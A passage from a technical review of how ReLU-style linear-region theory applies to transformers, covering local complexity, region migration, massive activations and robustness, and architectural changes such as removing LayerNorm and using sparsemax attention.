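In the original three-neuron network, a frame centered at the input $(0.4, 0.4)$, with radius 0.3 along the two axes, has four points. The first two neurons are positive at all four. The third has pre-activations of 0.1 at two points and $-0.5$ at the other two, so the local complexity is 1. With a radius of 0.15, the local complexity is 0, although the diagonal boundary is only 0.141 from the input. A frame of the same radius turned by 45° would reach the boundary.

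The frame misses far more boundaries in high dimensions because few of its directions point towards any given boundary. A frame of 12 random directions in 768 dimensions typically reaches only about 7% of its radius towards a given hyperplane. The count is therefore more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model than for estimating how many regions lie within a distance $r$.

Beyond the first layer, the method makes a second approximation by tracking only the corners of the neighbourhood, even though the network bends the whole neighbourhood. In an image classifier, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for radii up to 0.014, but at larger radii distortion grew almost exponentially with depth. They also computed exact region counts for a small ReLU network at 20 points in training, and the exact and approximate curves rose and fell together.

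Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity without a frame. They add Gaussian noise to the biases and calculate the expected density of boundaries at each input. Averaged over the data and the noise, it is approximately

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|\nabla z_k(x)\|\; \rho(z_k(x)) \,\big],$$

where the sum covers the neurons that can affect the output at $x$, $\nabla z_k$ is the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the network's input, and $\rho$ is the density of the noise. A neuron thus contributes more if its pre-activation is close to zero or changes quickly as the input moves.

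Patel and Montúfar prove that this density is, up to constants, an upper bound on the function's total variation over the data. This suggests a link with robustness, but only a loose one, because the bound concerns an average over inputs, while an attacker looks for the worst direction at a single input.

### What the count means with GELU

The count uses only the signs of pre-activations, so the same code runs on a GELU network, but there a sign change doesn't mark a switch between two affine maps. If the frame moves a pre-activation from $-0.01$ to $0.01$, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's rises from 0.492 to 0.508. The count would leave out a GELU neuron at 0.3, even though its slope changes by 0.73 per unit of pre-activation, almost as fast as at zero, where the rate is 0.80.

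For a GELU transformer, local complexity therefore estimates how many neurons are near the middle of their gates, where the layer curves most. A falling count suggests that the function is becoming closer to linear around the data. Measuring how much the Jacobian changes across the frame would test this directly.

### Boundaries move away from the data

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues found a similar delay in robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, began to classify such examples correctly after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images.

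In these experiments, local complexity near the data usually fell after initialisation, rose until the network fitted the training data, and then fell again. The second fall always began before the delayed improvement in accuracy or robustness. Training on random labels, which the network can only memorise, made the rise last longer.

Humayun and colleagues drew the exact regions on flat slices through the input space of a digit classifier to see where the boundaries had moved. Late in training, two windows near the decision boundary, where the predicted digit changes, contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions. Two windows of the same size further away contained 32,018 and 33,273. They call this movement region migration. The migration leaves the function simpler around the data and lets the function change sharply between classes.

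Two GELU transformers showed the same pattern. One learned modular addition, and its local complexity fell as it grokked. The other was a GPT model with 12 layers and 12 heads that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. The second fall in its local complexity began before test accuracy peaked and continued while the model became robust to small changes in its token embeddings. Maps of a slice through three training inputs show dense boundaries around the inputs at step 197. By step 372,759, the boundaries had moved away, especially in the deeper layers.

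Networks do not always behave this way, despite the paper's title. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using statistics from a batch of training examples, pulls boundaries towards the data. Adding it to an image classifier removed the delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset with batch normalisation, local complexity kept rising. The paper also offers no theory of why the boundaries move so late.

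### Can one large coordinate push the boundaries away?

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations (extreme values in a few coordinates) cause region migration. The argument starts from the distance between a layer's input $x$ and a neuron's boundary, $|w\cdot x + b|/\|w\|$. Let $x_k$ be the massive coordinate and $x_{-k}$ the rest of the vector, and split $w$ in the same way. The proposition assumes a ReLU layer and, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

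$$\|x_{-k}\| < \eta\,|x_k| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_k| > \eta\,\|w_{-k}\| \ \text{ for every neuron.}$$

The first condition makes one coordinate dominate the vector, and the second prevents the other weights from cancelling its effect. The rest of the vector can then change the pre-activation by at most $\eta\,|x_k|\,\|w_{-k}\|$, so

$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \frac{|x_k|\big(|w_k| - \eta\|w_{-k}\|\big) - |b|}{\|w\|}.$$

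The bracket is positive, so a large enough $x_k$ puts every boundary in the layer as far away as desired.

The second condition matters in the three-neuron network. At the input $(10, 1)$, the third neuron's boundary is 7.07 away, and this distance grows with the first coordinate. But the second neuron does not depend on that coordinate, so its boundary stays 1 away however large the coordinate gets.

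In a layer of GPT-2 small's size with random weights, about 78% of the neurons would satisfy the condition if the massive coordinate were 100 times as long as the rest of the vector. For all 3,072 neurons to satisfy it, the coordinate would typically have to be tens of thousands of times as long as the rest. The guarantee for a whole layer is therefore unrealistic with random weights, but the massive coordinate could still move most of the boundaries away.

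Fahradyan and colleagues extend the result to a stack of ReLU layers with residual connections. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a positive massive coordinate cannot shrink as layers add to it. A perturbation can also grow, by up to a factor of $1+\alpha$ per layer, where $\alpha$ is the largest norm of any weight matrix. With $\alpha = 1$ and 12 layers, the perturbation could be 2,048 times its original size at the last layer, so the massive coordinate must be large enough to allow for that growth.

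The theorem leaves out attention and normalisation, as the researchers acknowledge. It also describes a coordinate that only grows, which doesn't hold near the end of real language models. Sun and colleagues found that one or a few late blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

### Removing the massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness rose. This held for image classifiers, a GPT trained on Shakespeare and the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. Unlike batch normalisation, the layer normalisation in the transformers did not prevent delayed robustness. The attacks on the language models changed the token embeddings directly. Someone typing a prompt can only swap whole tokens, which moves the embeddings much further, so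 these results do not show that the models resist adversarial prompts.

Many things change together during training, so the researchers also set the largest activations in trained models to zero. In the table below, consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
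|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

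In all three models, removing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency, while removing random ones changed little. The researchers take this as evidence that massive activations cause region migration and contribute to robustness.

The collapse in accuracy makes the second part of that conclusion uncertain. Fahradyan and colleagues measured consistency because accuracy under attack is hard to interpret when a model already makes many more mistakes without an attack. But a damaged model's predictions are often less confident too, so a weaker attack can change them. The random control doesn't address this, because removing a few ordinary values does almost no damage. A better control would be to damage the model in another way until its accuracy fell by the same amount.

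Comparing the three models also doesn't favour local complexity as the explanation. Local complexity rose by about 30% in both ViT Tiny and Pythia, but consistency fell by 45% of its original value in ViT Tiny and by 85% in Pythia. The loss of consistency followed the loss of accuracy more closely, since accuracy fell by 17% in ViT Tiny and 49% in Pythia. Three models are too few to be conclusive, and Pythia's consistency was so low to begin with that it had little room to fall.

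Zeroing is also an unusually harsh intervention. Fahradyan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mingjie Sun and others that found that setting massive activations to zero badly hurts a language model's performance, while setting them to their average value barely changes it. The later layers evidently depend on these activations as constants.

The clearest evidence for the geometric claim comes from a digit classifier, a ReLU network with residual connections, where the regions are exact. Zeroing the dominant activation entering its last layer increased the number of regions in a slice through the data from 3,083 to 4,558.

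### What distance means after normalisation

In a transformer, the feed-forward neurons receive a vector of fixed length, so a massive activation cannot move it arbitrarily far from their boundaries. Let the massive coordinate be $t > 0$ and the rest of the vector $u$. With the gain folded into the weights, RMSNorm gives a neuron the pre-activation

$$z = \sqrt d\;\frac{w_k\,t + w_{-k}\cdot u}{\sqrt{t^2 + \|u\|^2}} + b \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt d\, w_k + b \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

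The distance to the boundary levels off at a limit that doesn't depend on $u$, so unless that limit is zero, the neuron ends up with the same sign for every token that has the massive coordinate. Sun and colleagues observed something close to this in trained models, where normalisation turns the vectors with massive activations into nearly constant ones. In the limit, the layer would be robust because it ignored the rest of its input, so a model that has to distinguish tokens must stay well short of that.

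Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations in every token's vector in their GPT and in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. In a small vision transformer, they found them in the one token the model uses for classification. They suggest that a model needs massive activations wherever it makes a prediction, which a language model does at every token. But Llama 2 has them in only a few tokens. The proposal gives no reason to expect Llama 2's other tokens to be protected, and the researchers leave this for future work.

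*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that very large residual vectors have a limited direct role in a forward pass, because attention and feed-forward layers receive normalised inputs. It proposes that massive activations regulate gradients during training instead. Normalisation removes a vector's length from the output, but its Jacobian still contains a factor of $1/\|x\|$. When $x$ is large, this factor shrinks the gradient in Patel and Montúfar's formula, and therefore the density of boundaries measured in the residual stream, even if every pre-activation stays the same.

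Zeroing the massive coordinate reverses the effect. If that coordinate is 100 and the rest of the vector has length 10, removing it shortens the vector from 100.5 to 10. The next normalisation magnifies everything that remains about ten times, including the frame and any adversarial perturbation. The larger frame cuts more boundaries and the larger perturbation changes more predictions, although no boundary has moved relative to the weights. The rise in local complexity and the loss of robustness could both result from this magnification, and a smooth network without boundaries would lose robustness in the same way. If so, massive activations may well make a transformer more robust, but counting boundaries doesn't help explain why.

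A more convincing experiment would use models that perform normally but never develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues produced such models by changing the normalisation, which suppressed massive activations without making the models worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit attention biases that do not form if the architecture supplies explicit ones. If models without massive activations also became robust late in training, massive activations could not be necessary for that robustness.

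### Do boundaries separate meanings?

Region migration concerns how many boundaries lie near the data. Black and colleagues had earlier asked whether the boundaries also follow differences in meaning. They ran GPT-2 small on text from the Pile and clustered the sign patterns of feed-forward neurons in one or more layers. In early layers, one group contained "http" and "https". Later layers had more abstract groups, such as different terms for the patients in a medical trial.

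Black and colleagues also clustered the pre-activations without reducing them to signs, and most of those clusters had a single clear meaning too. So the experiment doesn't show that regions are better units than ordinary neighbourhoods of similar vectors. They remark that any network computing a roughly smooth function should treat nearby vectors alike. Their evidence is a set of example clusters, with no score and no comparison to an untrained language model. Some clusters, such as the one for decimal points, contain essentially one token, so sorting the text by token would find them too.

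Black and colleagues used an image classifier, InceptionV1, rather than a language model to test whether boundaries are denser between meanings. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons whose signs differed between the two, from a chosen layer to the output. They divided this count by the distance between the two activation vectors at that layer, because images of different classes are further apart and would have more boundaries between them anyway. The density was slightly higher between classes than within them ($t = -14.7$, far beyond chance). This gap widened towards the output, where the activations reflect the class more closely, and was absent in an untrained network.

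But dividing by distance may not completely remove the effect of distance. The number of random hyperplanes through the origin that separate two vectors grows with the angle between them, and the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. For vectors of equal length, the measured density would be 6% higher at 90° than at 60°, even if the boundaries had no relation to meaning. InceptionV1's boundaries need not pass through the origin, so the actual bias could be different, but bias matters when the measured effect is small. The untrained network may be a poor check for this bias, because its activations for different images converge, leaving little difference in distance to correct for.

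A related prediction by Black and colleagues was only partly successful. They expected boundaries to be dense where scaling an activation vector up or down changes the predicted class, but the boundaries were densest about halfway between the vector and the origin. As they scaled the vector up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed often. The same peak in density appeared for activations made of random noise, but not in an untrained network.

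For language models, the closest evidence comes from Janiak and colleagues, who found that the output jumps partway between two prompts. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. This resembles region migration, although the experiment measured the output directly rather than counting boundaries.

Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches on either side of the jump as regions of similar meaning. In their hand-picked examples, the output changed gradually between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" but jumped between "was very" and "was in". But in a larger sample, the pairs with the most gradual change consistently ended in the same token, even when the prompts had nothing else in common. In one such pair, a fragment about striking up a tune and one about selling furniture both ended in "the". The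 researchers changed the last token's vector just after the first layer, where it still largely reflects the token itself, so the jumps in the larger sample may separate different words more than different meanings.

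## Can a transformer be changed so that the exact theory applies?

Researchers have built working language models without smooth activations, without normalisation and without softmax, mostly to make them faster or easier to analyse. Each change makes part of the exact region theory apply again, but usually makes the model slightly worse. Even all three changes together don't make a transformer piecewise affine, because attention still multiplies one function of the input by another.

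### ReLU in place of smooth activations

Replacing a trained model's activation function with ReLU severely damages its performance at first, as Kong and colleagues' experiment on Llama showed, but further training repairs most of the damage. *ReLU Strikes Back* converted two models and fine-tuned them on 30 billion tokens, about 3% as many as Llama was originally trained on. Average accuracy on nine tasks was then 65.2% for Falcon 7B, down from 66.8% before the conversion, and 67.1% for Llama 7B, down from 68.4%. The fine-tuning itself may account for part of the gap. OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch, performed about equally well with ReLU, GELU and SiLU.

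*Stochastic activations* (2025) trains the model with SiLU first, then switches to ReLU for the final part of training.

How much of the exact theory applies after conversion depends on the layer. Falcon's feed-forward layers have no gate, so each one becomes exactly affine on every region, and the matrix $MDW$ again gives both the output and the derivative. Llama's layers keep their second projection and become piecewise quadratic. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a variant, dReLU, that applies ReLU to both projections. This adds a second set of flat boundaries, but the layer is still piecewise quadratic because each unit computes the product of its two projections where both are positive.

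Getting affine pieces means dropping the gate. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and compared them on seven benchmarks:

| Feed-forward layer | Mean accuracy | Inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, SiLU | 47.1% | no exact regions |
| Gated, ReLU | 46.4% | quadratic |
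| Plain ReLU, same number of parameters | 46.6% | affine |

A difference of half a percentage point is small, but it may grow with scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size and reached 1% of the training loss, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to a 20 to 25% speed-up in pretraining. Squared ReLU is a hard-gated unit whose two projections are identical, so its boundaries are flat but its pieces are quadratic. Plain ReLU has linear pieces, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much worse a large model would perform with it.

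In Cetin and colleagues' gated ReLU model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 hidden units in a layer were nonzero for a given token. A mild penalty on the activations cut that average to 29, with accuracy at 46.2%. This makes sign patterns easier to read, because a person can inspect 29 active units by hand.

### Models without normalisation

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models by replacing each vector's standard deviation with a fixed average. What remains is affine and folds into the neighbouring weights. Removing every LayerNorm at once destroys the model, so the researchers removed them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They compared the results with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm:

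| GPT-2 model | Original loss | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses are on OpenWebText, the data used for fine-tuning. Training for longer did not close the gap. On the Pile, the XL model's median loss hardly changed, but its average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

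GPT-2's neurons have biases, so with LayerNorm their boundaries in the residual stream are circular cones. Removing LayerNorm eliminates the division by the norm and makes these boundaries flat. If ReLU also replaced GELU, each feed-forward layer would be exactly piecewise affine in the residual vector.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually removed normalisation during pretraining instead. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all but the final normalisation raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing every normalisation raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%. The final normalisation is the hardest to remove. Once the correct token has the highest score, lengthening the last vector makes the model more confident and lowers the loss, so training keeps lengthening it. A final normalisation prevents this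 because its output doesn't depend on the length of its input. Kanavalau and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that keeps the vector's length near a target.

Keeping a final RMSNorm does little harm to the geometry. It divides every token's score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring token stays the same.

### Smooth substitutes do not restore regions

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced normalisation with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$ to each entry separately. In LLaMA models trained on 200 billion tokens, this raised the loss by 0.01 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and left it unchanged at 34 and 70 billion. This is by far the best evidence that large models can do without normalisation. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that another S-shaped function, Derf, performs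 better than DyT in several domains, including images and DNA.

Neither function brings linear regions back. Both are analytic, so the argument that rules out linear regions for GELU applies to them as well. DyT even loses something that RMSNorm preserves. Take a neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. After DyT its pre-activation is

$$z = 2\tanh x_1 - \tanh x_2,$$

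which is $-0.09$ at $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $0.53$ at $(1, 3)$. The boundary is curved, and multiplying the input by ten switches the neuron on. After RMSNorm the neuron would stay off along that whole direction.

*SCALAR* (2025), a study of how interpretable features interact, used DyT because it acts on each entry separately, which makes the Jacobian of the feed-forward block easier to compute. But DyT does not make that Jacobian constant across a region.

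A bounded piecewise-affine function would restore the regions that the exact theory needs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried a piecewise-affine normalisation called BandNorm in a model the size of GPT-2 small. It raised the loss by 0.184, far more than removing LayerNorm after training did.

### Exact attribution against stable directions

Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method, exact. The method estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, adds directly to a token's score. In a model with LayerNorm, the estimate is approximate because the method holds the final normalisation scale fixed, although deleting the component would change that scale.

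For example, suppose the final normalisation divides a vector by its length, and each entry of the result is one token's score. The vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the component $(3, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$, so the component's true direct effect is $(0.6, -0.2)$. Attribution at the fixed scale divides the component by the original length, 5, and gives $(0.6, 0)$, which doesn't show that the component lowers the second score. If the model always divides by 5, both calculations give $(0.6, 0)$.

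The average error across the attention heads of GPT-2 small was 49% of the average effect, and zero in the version without LayerNorm.

The gain is limited to the direct path to the output, where the final normalisation layer is the only obstacle. Kanavalau and colleagues' default models keep that layer, so they would not benefit. Attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt, was no more accurate after normalisation was removed. The researchers had expected an improvement and concluded that other nonlinearities probably limit the method.

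The forum post warns, however, that without LayerNorm, scaling a vector could again move it into a different region. This is true of GPT-2 but not of a Llama layer, whose regions are cones with or without RMSNorm. Even in GPT-2, the problem may be smaller than it sounds, because vectors vary less in length after LayerNorm is removed. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. Fine-tuning included a penalty that encourages this, but the researchers saw the same change without the penalty.

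So removal seems worthwhile for finding which head produced a prediction. It gives up a guarantee about whether a direction keeps its effect when scaled, but that guarantee held for only one layer at a time.

### Attention with exact zeros

ReLU attention is the most direct way to get the cubic pieces of Lai and colleagues' theorem. But its weights need not sum to one, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that it cannot naturally compute averages, since repeating the input doubles the output. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that dividing by the number of tokens was important for accuracy. With that division, ReLU attention approached or matched softmax on images.

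For a fixed number of tokens, this division is by a constant, so the theorem still applies. But those vision transformers also normalised their queries and keys, which the theorem doesn't allow. The results come only from images, so they don't show how the change would affect a language model's performance. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) proposes a variant for long inputs, where the computation needed for softmax attention grows with the square of the length.

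Sparsemax keeps the weights summing to one. It takes the list of scores and returns the closest list of non-negative weights with a sum of 1. For two tokens, the second token's weight is

$$\frac{1 + s_2 - s_1}{2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The weights are piecewise linear in the scores, and many are exactly zero. In the earlier example with single-number tokens 0 and $t$, the scores are 0 and $t^2$, so the second token's output is

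$$\tfrac12\,t\,(1 + t^2) \ \text{ for } |t| < 1, \qquad t \ \text{ for } |t| \ge 1.$$

The output is cubic in the middle. Outside, where one token takes all the weight, it is affine.

Sparsemax attention is therefore piecewise cubic like ReLU attention, but its output stays in the convex hull of the value vectors. It also makes the dimension bound of Balestriero and colleagues informative, because the number of tokens with nonzero weight varies with the text and can be counted without an arbitrary threshold.

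Most recent work uses a compromise called entmax, which is softmax when its parameter $\alpha$ is 1 and sparsemax when it is 2. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) trained Llama-style models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters at $\alpha = 1.5$, and they matched or beat softmax models on standard benchmarks. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko and Pitorro, 2025) made the temperature a learned parameter, and on some synthetic tasks the model worked on inputs up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

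At $\alpha = 1.5$ the zeros are exact, so the boundaries are sharp, but the pieces are no longer polynomials. If two tokens' scores differ by $d$, with $|d| \le 2$, the higher-scoring token has the weight

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{|d|}{8}\sqrt{8 - d^2}.$$

The square root means that the spline theorem does not cover these models.

### All the changes in one model

Somani combined the replacements in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model uses LeakyReLU, which is piecewise linear like ReLU but multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

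| Model | OpenWebText loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.134 | – |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 0.063 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed | 3.206 | 0.072 |

Sparsemax causes nearly all of the drop in performance. The last model had 5,000 extra training steps, so removing LayerNorm probably hurts performance more than the table shows.

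This model is still not piecewise affine, even though it has no smooth or dividing operation left, because the scores multiply queries by keys and the resulting weights multiply the values. As with ReLU attention, each block can triple the polynomial degree. Somani notes that these products also remain the bottleneck for formal proofs about the model.

A transformer has affine regions if its attention weights are fixed, because the rest is then a ReLU-type network with skip connections. It also has them with sparsemax, ReLU attention, or the hard attention in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* if only one token varies and that token attends to a fixed context but not to itself. This holds for sparsemax because its weights are piecewise linear in the query when the keys are fixed.

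Somani used the first option to get a proof about a circuit that selects a single or a double closing quotation mark. He replaced learned attention heads with small programs that select tokens by identity and position, so the attention weights are constants for any given prompt. The final circuit has one feed-forward layer and one of these programmed heads. In exact arithmetic, its output was correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the selected mark stayed the same when every entry of the final vector changed by up to 0.01.

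The robustness guarantee makes little use of region geometry, since only an affine map follows the final vector. The proof doesn't cover other prompts, and Somani stresses that it applies to the rebuilt model rather than the original.

### Does a converted model speak for the original?

A converted model can recover the original's behaviour by a different mechanism. When Somani put the programs into a model with about 8,000 parameters and fine-tuned all of it, the model solved its tasks again but bypassed the programs. At GPT-2 scale he therefore froze every parameter outside the programs. The GPT-2-scale model also had a backup route before any fine-tuning, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two relevant heads deleted.

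The evidence that ReLU conversion preserves mechanisms is indirect. *ReLU Strikes Back* found that the distribution of pre-activations barely changed during fine-tuning. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that converting GELU models lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and left the share of negative pre-activations almost unchanged. Very different weights can produce the same share, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the weights hardly changed. ReLU also erases the differences between negative pre-activations that Kong and colleagues linked to Llama's grammar. A converted model that recovers its grammar must therefore carry that information some other way, and an average over all neurons might not show the change.

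The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are more confident than the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Three neurons in the original's last layer help to regulate confidence, and fixing any of them at its average value raises the loss. Doing the same in the converted model has no effect, so a researcher who studied only that model would wrongly conclude that these neurons do nothing in the original. Fine-tuning alone, with LayerNorm kept, also weakened them.

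The researchers recommend caution in using their converted models as stand-ins for the originals. A finding about a converted model is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested by repeating the intervention on the original. OPT avoids this problem in its feed-forward layers, where the regions are exact because the model was trained with ReLU from the start. But OPT is an old and weaker model. Its 6.7-billion-parameter version averaged 59.8% on the nine tasks, compared with 68.4% for Llama 7B.
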